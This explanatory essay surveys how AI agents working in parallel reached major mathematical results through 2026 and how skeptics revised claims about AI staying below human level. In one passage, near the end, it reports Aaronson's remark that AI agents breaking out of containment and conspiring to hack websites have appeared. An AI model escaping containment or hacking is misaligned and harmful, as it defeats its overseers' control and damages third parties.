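Thinking faster or reorganizing the work can't shorten every wait. If a solvent has to sit in a steel drum for six months to show whether it corrodes the steel, the test takes six months no matter how many copies of the AI are running. Suppose a project needs one month of thinking and six months of testing. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would take six months instead of seven.

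A commenter on Hadshar's post named real-world experiments as one reason her comparisons might overstate how dramatic GPT2030 would be. The commenter also thought such a model would probably need far more examples than a person to learn the same thing, so 2,500 years of learning might teach it much less than 2,500 years of study would teach a person.

More copies could still help with experiments. They could design better ones, rule some out by calculation, or run a hundred tests at once if someone supplied the laboratories. How much time this would save varies greatly between fields. Pure mathematics needs no laboratory, but a drug trial can't finish until patients have had time to get better or worse.

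### Mistakes that copies share

Ten thousand copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas ten thousand people would each make somewhat different ones. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, warns that when such copies agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a related problem, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

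A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. If $n$ estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent advisers, and ten thousand copies are worth hardly any more.

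If translation software leaves out a "not" in one contract out of fifty, a firm that uses it to translate a thousand contracts in an afternoon will get about twenty faulty ones. The firm could have another copy of the software proofread them all, but that copy might well miss the same errors.

Copies can still be useful reviewers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes agents that checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument, and the second agent checked the point and dropped its approach. A copy that starts from different notes or has a different job can notice what another copy missed. It is hard to predict how often this will happen, so a proof checker that doesn't share the model's weaknesses is valuable.

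### Coordination

Large groups of agents also interfere with each other's work. When they work on the same files, one agent's change can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues report that changes in large projects therefore have to pass through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck. In a programming project at Anthropic, each agent had to claim a task by writing a small text file, so that no two agents would work on the same task.

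Some problems appear only at very high speed. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, says one of its groups of agents peaked at about 1,000 code changes per second. Human teams stay consistent through meetings and code review, which are far too slow for that rate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but do worse as long-term colleagues with separate goals and nobody in charge.

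These problems haven't prevented very large projects. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used a total of 30,000 agents to rewrite a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in Lean within a week. They estimate that this cost no more than a human team's salaries would have.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Mathematicians have since been working toward a version that a computer can check, which means writing out every step a human reader would fill in. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to do this since 2024, with a five-year grant.

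In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic research model finished the job in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens in all. A person thinking at Steinhardt's human rate would need 23 years without sleep, or 100 working years of 2,000 hours each, to get through that many tokens. The token count is a poor guide to how long people would have taken on the job, because it includes failed attempts and much repetitive code, but nobody expected people to finish within a few weeks.

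The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, which kept a shared map of the theorems and showed agents what to attempt next. The researcher in charge occasionally suggested priorities, but people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part of the proof. They finished it that evening. The model learned from what mathematicians write, so it isn't surprising that the estimate sounds like one a human mathematician would give, but the agents worked much faster than that.

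Martin describes a second run, from November, in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run. They used a third as many tokens, and no researcher directed them. The extra copies don't account for all of the speedup, because the agents also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results already proved in the first run.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

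The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company produced a computer-checked version in 24 days, with its staff directing dozens of agents. This version is 43.1 million lines of Lean.

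Nie and colleagues note that people took six years to produce a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one major part of the classification, and announced it in 2012. The comparison is rough and exaggerates the difference, because those people also had to build much of the library of group theory that their proof needed. The difference would still be very large after any reasonable correction.

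Humans gave more direction here than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and say that the agents began with a blueprint and followed the original published proof.

Both projects are strong evidence that many copies of an AI can work faster than human experts. A few dozen agents did in days or weeks work that would have taken expert teams years, and no agent needed to understand the subject better than those experts. The projects are much weaker evidence that AI can understand mathematics more deeply than humans, because mathematicians had already found the proofs. Buzzard, who checked the Fermat proof on his own computer, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

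The classification project did involve some new mathematics, including a new result in group theory. Axiom found 34 places where the published record needed more than a minor correction. The most serious was a flaw in the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is part of the proof, and the team had to use a different argument.

Both jobs also suited large groups of agents unusually well. When a proof is already known, the agents know in advance what the pieces are, so most of them can start at once, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Someone looking for a new proof often can't tell what to try next until the last idea has failed, so more of the work must be done in order. Most work outside mathematics and programming has no automatic checker, so extra copies can produce drafts much faster than people can review them.

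## How the claim changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2022, the claim was that language models could not surpass the people who write on the internet. By the end of 2026, those who still thought models fell short were mostly comparing them with Einstein, or with the few mathematicians who start new branches of their subject. By then, hardly any leading model still learned by imitation alone, either. Most of the results behind these changes come from mathematics, where it is fairly easy to tell what a claim ruled out and when a model did it.

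### Internet authors and olympiad medalists

The earliest version of the claim is known mainly from its opponents' writing, and almost none of the people who made it are named. Examples include the report of small talk at a housewarming party and a 2023 post in which Yudkowsky asks whether predicting internet text ever requires more intelligence than its smartest writer has. "Human level" could therefore mean the level of typical people who post online or the level of the best of them. The claim was about models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose knowledge and skill came almost entirely from pre-training.

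By contrast, in the June 2023 essay that introduced GPT2030, Steinhardt predicted that a leading model of 2030 would probably be superhuman at several specific tasks, including mathematics.

Two years later, in July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The contest is for high-school students, so the reference human was one of the best teenage problem-solvers in the world. This refuted the claim about typical internet authors, few of whom could solve even one problem. It did not refute the claim about the best authors, because professional mathematicians also write on the internet and the problems were puzzles with known answers.

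Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a similar point at the time, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. Litt wrote that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. On whether AI was now clearly close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote "Obviously not," but he added that some or all of the obstacles might be overcome soon.

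The proof came sixteen months later. Litt was probably still right that an olympiad medal was poor evidence for it. But the proof badly surprised anyone who had taken his comment as a forecast or thought Steinhardt's date of 2030 was early.

### "Never done anything important"

In February 2025, five months before the olympiad, Cole Wyeth set a different standard. In a post that Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, quotes at length, Wyeth wrote that language models "have never done anything important." He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science."

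Most people, like the models Wyeth discussed, have never proved a theorem that anyone cares about, so his reference human was a productive researcher. That is a much higher standard than the typical internet author, and a different kind from an exam. Like Patel, he found the models' failure telling because they had memorized so much.

Demski asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample, and thought one was plausible. His reason, which bears on step 2 of the objection, was an earlier experiment. Researchers had trained a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. No single training document contained the answer, but the researchers knew it already, which Demski conceded was the weakness of the example.

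Readers offered some real candidates, including FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of short programs and an evolutionary search kept the best. In an eight-dimensional grid three units wide, it found 512 points with no three on a line, a larger set of this kind (called a cap set) than any known before. A skeptic replied that the language model was only one part of the system. Another candidate was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, who credited language models with suggesting a conjecture and finding a neater proof of it than their own. But they had already proved the result themselves, and they had picked the neater proof from among many wrong ones.

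Wyeth then appears to have replied that "proving any open conjecture in mathematics which was not constructed for the purpose" would count. That is an unusually good test because people on both sides could recognize a pass. Another commenter predicted that if people give humans all the credit for joint work until a model can do every part alone, that moment will feel like a sudden jump, even though the model will have been doing more and more of the work for years.

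In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method devised by Yurii Nesterov in 1983 always settles on the lowest point. According to Quanta Magazine, the model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu checked each one, kept the good parts and fed them back. A simplified version took about twelve hours over three days. The problem had been open for 42 years and had not been invented to test AI, but Ryu had plainly done a good share of the work. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave people a week to answer ten research-level questions using AI models, and the models solved more than half. Litt, who in January had judged that the models of the day could handle roughly contest-level problems, wrote after First Proof that the technology was "very likely" bigger than the computer.

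OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 passed Wyeth's test outright. The claim about connections also failed. In 1966, Erdős posed problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. People who tried it usually began by restating it in terms of probability. A GPT model solved it without doing so, but Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Nature that the solution still implied a link between numbers and probability.

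Nobody can check one part of Wyeth's claim before 2035, which is that models had written nothing anyone would want to read ten years later.

### Einstein as the standard

In January 2026, between Ryu's proof and the unit distance result, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind set the highest standard of all in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). His reference human is Albert Einstein between 1907 and 1915, when Einstein worked out general relativity, the modern theory of gravity.

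Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

He argues that neither induction nor deduction can have produced general relativity. Induction had almost nothing in the data to learn from. Newton's laws predicted nearly everything, and experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity pulls equally on a given mass whatever it is made of. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found hardly any to reduce. Deduction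 needs premises, and those were missing. Einstein got them from thought experiments, above all the idea that acceleration feels just like gravity.

Zahavy concedes that a language model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest of general relativity. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed the theory by two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find errors of that kind, so he leaves most of the work to machines but still relies on people to choose the assumptions.

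The argument about data is good, but it is about training. It explains why a model that learned only from planetary positions would have kept Newton's theory. It applies less to a trained model asked to look for contradictions in physics, and Zahavy himself thinks such a model could notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's idea of time. The case against such a model then depends on whether choosing the right way to resolve the conflict requires something like Einstein's physical imagination, and one physicist's notebooks are weak evidence that it does. Zahavy wants to supply this imagination with models that simulate the physical world.

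No result since then tests the claim. Mathematical proofs start from axioms that everyone already has, so under Zahavy's classification even the proofs of late 2026 are deduction, which he had already conceded language models can do. Almost no physicist has ever done what he says language models cannot do.

### From "language models" to "imitation alone"

Wyeth and Zahavy both made claims about language models in general, but by then the term included a rather different kind of model. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, which learned through large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon released similar models. Step 1 of the objection describes only part of how developers train models of this kind.

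Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the essay on the era of experience, is the clearest example of how the claim adapted. In the late 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that large language models are "about mimicking people" and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because they have no goal. Patel objected that a model that wins an olympiad gold medal must have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different from learning how the physical world behaves. He said mathematics is more like planning, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but consequences in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

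In May 2026 Sutton turned this into a general argument about discovery, summarized in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He begins with an old joke from a referee's report: the work is both novel and good, but the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes any system that only learns from examples. Its good output is usually good because of the examples, and when it produces something new, it has no way to test whether the new output is better. Sutton argues that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work, and that a model that only generates does just the first of these.

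Suppose a model writes a thousand attempted proofs of an open conjecture and exactly one is right. A user who picks an attempt at random has a one in a thousand chance of getting the correct proof, while a user who runs the same thousand through a proof checker will always find it. A developer who then trains the model on that proof makes it more likely to succeed on the next problem.

In the chess experiment, the models beat their sources by choosing the most common move. A majority vote wouldn't find the right proof, which occurs only once, and new ideas are by definition uncommon, so Sutton's argument is consistent with the experiment.

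"Human level" here means being able to do work that is both new and good, which is close to Wyeth's standard and much lower than Zahavy's. But Sutton applies the argument to far fewer systems, only "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. He describes AlphaGo, AlphaProof and even Claude Code as "capable of true creativity and true discovery." Claude Code, for example, can test its output by running the programs it writes.

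Sutton's definition oddly exempts some models trained purely by imitation. Text on the internet includes referee reports, corrections and marked homework, so a model that imitates it can learn to criticize as well as to write. If the model drafts a proof, reviews it and starts again, it is evaluating its own output, and the definition exempts it from the claim. The claim could be about how developers train a model or about how people run it. Only the first version is about an imitation ceiling, and it is harder to defend, because a model trained by imitation might criticize its own drafts well enough to help select the better ones.

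The narrower claim stopped applying to the leading systems because they were also trained with reinforcement learning. A discovery by such a system can't refute the claim, and the claim gives no reason to expect that the system will stop improving at any particular level.

### Counterexamples and known techniques

Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, lists a run of results that began in July 2026. On July 10 a public OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved the fifty-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour, though a user had told it to spend at least eight. On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Two more conjectures, one of them 153 years old, turned out to be false before the end of the month. On August 1 OpenAI published ten results from an internal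 version of its next model, Astra, and estimated that finding all ten had cost roughly $2,000.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which compute new coordinates for each point by adding and multiplying the old ones. For example, one polynomial map sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2,\ y)$, and another undoes it by sending $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2,\ y)$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. A single map that meets this condition but can't be undone by a polynomial map is enough to refute the conjecture, and checking such a map takes only algebra.

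People disagreed about how significant the counterexample was. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought that finding one was a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been, and that it mostly showed there are "a lot of polynomials." In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he compared it to Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured." Tao worked through the example and judged it highly unlikely that the model had found it by brute force.

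In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) turned such doubts into a general claim. The essay divided AI's results in mathematics into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, like the Jacobian result. Others applied known techniques to problems where no expert had thought of using them, like the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. According to the essay, none had required an extensive new theory, and "true novelty" was "still largely beyond" AI's reach.

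The human standard had risen again, this time to mathematicians who build theories, whom models hadn't matched. Many good mathematicians make a living by applying known techniques where nobody had thought to use them, and the essay readily calls this a form of creativity. It also expressed confidence that AI would eventually match the theory builders, and guessed "sooner rather than later."

A result from around the same time didn't fit the two categories very well, because it wasn't a counterexample and didn't seem to be an old trick. It concerned the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter for prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. On August 10 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this lower bound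 to 67.2%. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea," which the result seemed to provide.

Maynard was much less hopeful about the hypothesis itself. Even a bound of 100% wouldn't prove it, because infinitely many zeros can include exceptions that make up 0% of the total. In comments that TechSpot published, he said that "even being very optimistic," he saw no pathway from any of these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

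### The proofs of autumn 2026

In September an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluids can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes the result as proof that the equations are fundamentally flawed. A long dispute followed over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians.

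A defender of the August claim could call this a counterexample, since one flow that breaks down is enough to show that flows don't always behave well. But it doesn't fit the label well, because proving that the flow breaks down is the hard part, whereas anyone with patience can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by multiplying out brackets.

On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once, and one of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Imagine a network of towns, each of which must choose one of $k$ colors. Every road has a rule that, for each color at one end, allows exactly one color at the other. If some coloring obeys all the rules, finding it is easy: choose a color for one town, follow the roads, and start again with another color if two rules clash. According to the conjecture, this breaks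 down as soon as a few rules have to be broken. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is a number of colors for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

- networks in which some coloring obeys at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules, and
- networks in which no coloring obeys more than a share $\varepsilon$.

A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The Unique Games Conjecture matters because it has many consequences. For example, suppose you want to divide towns into two groups so that as many roads as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

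Proving such a statement requires a construction, a recipe that turns any instance of a known hard problem into one of these networks. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the model's proof uses a completely new construction. The model proved something people already believed to be true, using a method they didn't have, and neither of the August categories covers that.

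Some of the other results do fit the second category. Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two of the problems, which "could not be farther apart." He still called the solutions deeply creative, and recalled the common wisdom that mathematicians each have only a few tricks and use them repeatedly. If relying on a known trick disqualifies a result, it also disqualifies a lot of human mathematics.

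Litt's contrast between an hour and a half and several months had not held up either. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each October result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

The October release also included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought it was "complete science fiction." Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. In its most practical form, the hypothesis limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of the true figure.

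Alpöge published a four-page note and millions of lines of Lean code. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. According to Alpöge, the method also extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a family of similar functions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof*, 2026).

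Maynard's remark in August may still have been correct, since he was talking about particular approaches, but a model working with a mathematician proved the hypothesis a little over three months later. No mathematician had managed to prove it in 167 years of trying, so on the narrow task of proving famous statements, the collaboration had surpassed the best humans. Sutton's claim was unaffected, because these systems use reinforcement learning and a proof checker, and he had exempted both.

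### How many of the results are counterexamples

The August claim was partly about proportions, so people could check it by counting. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of October's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

That share is hard to interpret without a figure for human mathematicians, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) supplied in December. Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. He also found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

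The two counts used different lists of problems but gave nearly the same share, so the first half of the August claim looks wrong for the autumn results. It may well have been fair for the summer, when the best-known results were mostly disproofs.

Neither count settles the second half, because a tally of proofs and disproofs doesn't separate old techniques from new ones, and nobody has read enough of the proofs to sort them that way. By Leech and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's model had worked on about 4,000 major problems and made progress on roughly 9% of them. The rest could need a new theory, or they could simply need a better model or more time.

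The table lists the main claims up to August 2026, each with the result relevant to it. The third column shows how the systems that the claims cover changed.

| Claim | What a model would have to match | Systems covered | Next result | What it left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023, mostly anonymous | People who write on the internet | Models with little beyond pre-training | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | The best of those writers |
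| February 2025, Wyeth | A researcher who finds something new | Language models | Unit distance disproof, May 2026 | Writing that people will read in ten years |
| January 2026, Zahavy | Einstein choosing his assumptions | Language models | None that tests it | All of it |
| May 2026, Sutton | Anyone whose work is both new and good | Models that don't evaluate their own output | None, since he exempts the systems behind the later proofs | All of it |
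| August 2026, Schneier on Security | A mathematician who builds a theory | Current AI | Unique Games, October 2026 | New theories |

### New theories and new questions

Noam Brown of OpenAI said after the August release that Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures." By December, this kind of theory-building was the main thing people still said AI couldn't do in mathematics.

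The part about questions is already doubtful. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, to look for large values of a quantity that describes ways of shuffling cards. According to Quanta Magazine, the program it wrote was so simple for certain numbers of cards that they studied it and found that the shuffles formed high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked about. One of them said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose." But the mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, saw the cubes and knew they were interesting.

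Claude's August result about the zeta function was also a by-product, since the task had been to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT as saying the result showed that AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it." The Ghrist paper had credited a language model with a conjecture by early 2025. The claim that models never raise anything new is false. A more defensible version is that no model has yet raised a question that mathematicians then spent years on, but a few months is too short to test that.

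Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. According to Plus Magazine, he expected it to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He was about to take leave from the University of Toronto to work at Google DeepMind, so he has an interest in the outcome, though he presumably took the job because he believed the prediction.

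New theories are harder to judge, regardless of how clever the models are, because people learn a theory's worth by using it on other problems. Alpöge says the method behind the Riemann proof extends beyond the original hypothesis, which is how a theory might look to someone who has not understood it. Nobody will know whether the 250,000 pages contain a theory or only an enormous number of steps until somebody has understood them.

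### Human understanding

Many mathematicians think the purpose of mathematics has always been understanding. David Bessis (2026) took the motto of *The fall of the theorem economy* from the geometer William Thurston, who said that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, and "not theorems, by themselves." Bessis wrote in April, before any of the famous problems had been solved, and Thurston died in 2012, so the view is much older than the results that mathematicians now use it to respond to.

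On September 11, a group of 25 Fields Medalists signed a similar declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept without qualification that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They object that solving a problem was only ever a "tool and proxy" for conceptual insight. Solving a famous problem used to mark progress because whoever solved it almost certainly had a new idea, which others then spent years simplifying until a student could learn it. A company that announces solutions by the hundred solves the problems without those years of work.

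The declaration doesn't claim any limit on what a model can do. The 25 would have the same objection even if a model were better than every living mathematician. In 2022, by contrast, the claim was that a model couldn't be better than the people it learned from.

In December, Silvia De Toffoli and Duede went further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and denied that there was a proof at all. They argue that the purpose of a proof is to let you see for yourself that a statement is true. To do that, it has to be intelligible, and mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. A formal proof that only a computer can follow is checkable, but it doesn't let a reader see for themselves that the statement is true. They think the flood of machine-written proofs should make mathematicians reconsider whether formal proof was ever the right ideal.

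Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had answered much of this in September, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed many times. Mathematicians accepted the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups even though it is too long and scattered for any individual to fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's work, as it sometimes does with people's work.

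The classification of the finite simple groups is a serious difficulty for De Toffoli and Duede. They allow that mathematicians rely on each other outside their own specialties, and they could say that somebody could understand each part of the classification, which may not be true of any part of the Riemann proof. But their argument is about what should be called a "proof". It gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a cryptographer or physicist who needs the result can use it whether or not it has a "proof" in their sense.

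A proof can also become intelligible some time after it is announced. Tao worked out an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample in a long exchange with GPT-5.6, within days of the announcement. The Riemann proof is far longer, and people may need years to extract its ideas, if it has any that people can extract. They will almost certainly use AI to do it. If a model writes the version that graduate students learn from, that model will also have met De Toffoli and Duede's standard.

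## When a changed claim is a correction and when it is a fault

Critics of AI raised their standard for "human level" from an internet author to Einstein in under four years, and people often accuse them of moving the goalposts. But a sensible person also changes a claim when the evidence changes. Four questions help to tell a correction from a fault:

1. Did the same person make both versions of the claim?
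2. Did the first version name a result that would refute it?
3. Did the person withdraw the first version once such a result came in?
4. Does the original conclusion still follow from the new version?

Suppose Ruth says in 2023 that no language model will ever prove an open conjecture, so language models are harmless. In 2026 a model proves one. Ruth now says that models can't build new theories, so they are harmless. She deserves credit for naming a result that could prove her wrong, but she hasn't admitted that she was wrong. Her new claim also doesn't support her conclusion, because a model could do plenty of harm without building a theory. Someone who had made only the second claim would have nothing to withdraw, but would still need a better argument that models are harmless.

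### Motte and bailey

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named a way of arguing after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, safe but dark and damp. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, enclosed by a ditch but hard to defend. The owners lived in the bailey, retreated to the motte under heavy attack, and returned once the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim somebody wants to make, and the motte is a modest claim that is easy to defend.

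Suppose the seller of the contract translation software advertises that it can replace a firm's legal translators. When the firm's lawyers complain about the missing "not", he replies that he only meant its average quality. His reply is a correction if he then changes the advertisement, but a fault if he leaves it, because he is answering an objection to a strong claim by defending a weaker one.

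The imitation-ceiling objection can be used the same way. Its bold version is that chatbots can't surpass people, while its modest version is Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which holds only for exact imitators under certain conditions. Someone who repeats the bold version but retreats to the theorem when challenged is doing what Shackel describes.

In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel explains that a motte and bailey differs from equivocation because the bold and modest claims can use entirely different words. An ambiguous phrase is one convenient way to set up the pair. His example is "morality is socially constructed", which sounds radical until the speaker explains that "morality" means people's beliefs about right and wrong. People can use "human level" in the same way.

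The post also covers cases where different people make the two claims. Shackel agrees that this is not a fallacy, since a fallacy needs a single argument. But if they all declare that they hold the same doctrine, he thinks it is fair to object when some push the bold version while relying on others to defend the modest one. That seems right for a school of thought with declared members. "AI skeptic" is a much looser label, and two people who share it may never have agreed on a doctrine.

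### Aaronson's complaint

In September 2026, about a week after the news of the Navier–Stokes solution, Aaronson complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) of a "neverending shell game". In this game, a critic says that of course AI can do what it has just done, that nobody ever denied it, and that the time to reconsider will be when AI does something further. Aaronson adds that the critic did deny it, and won't reconsider next time either.

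He applies the same standard to himself. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed on which signs should cause alarm. These included AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even one of the million-dollar Clay problems. He says those signs have now appeared, and that he was wrong and Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

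Aaronson names no critics, so his complaint can't show that any particular person is at fault. To show that, someone would have to find a critic's earlier denial.

His own test is whether that summer's news would have looked, in 2006, like the start of a runaway acceleration in AI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a similar thought experiment with people from 1995, most of whom would probably have called today's systems humanlike. Such tests show that standards have changed, but not that the change was a mistake. People used to treat chess as a sign of thinking, but they gave it less weight after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter attributes this kind of change to a wish to keep people special. That is probably part of the reason, but people also learned more about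 chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the game evidently required less general intelligence than they had thought.

It also helps if critics specify exactly which result would refute their claim. Aaronson notes that the Navier–Stokes solution applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, and that the case without one is still open. A critic who had only said "wake me when AI solves Navier–Stokes" could cite the open case to argue that AI hasn't solved it yet.

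### A bet conceded early

Litt is the clearest example of an honest revision. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 no AI model would write, on its own, a number theory paper that he judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He staked $750 against $250, which made sense only if he thought the chance of such a paper was below 25%.

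By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, just after OpenAI published Astra's ten results. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that no model had yet written such a paper, but that he expected one very soon. He could have held out for years, since he was the judge of quality.

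He also explained his mistake. Because the models had all the knowledge and still weren't doing good mathematics, he had concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths made up for their absence. Litt now makes a narrower claim, that the models' best work covers a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do. This doesn't look like a retreat, because he conceded that his first claim was wrong.

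### A skeptic's criterion

Tsvi's position in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Demski, is a harder case. Demski thought AGI was more likely than not by 2030. Tsvi argues that language models mostly copy ideas, while people originate them. For example, a child works out largely for herself what a chair is, and then learns the word.

Demski pointed to research on models that work out facts no training document states, like the model that identified Paris from distances. Tsvi replied that such a model only attaches a name to ideas it already has. Demski called this a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, after the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. He warned that people who draw such lines may be treating things AI merely hasn't done yet as fundamental.

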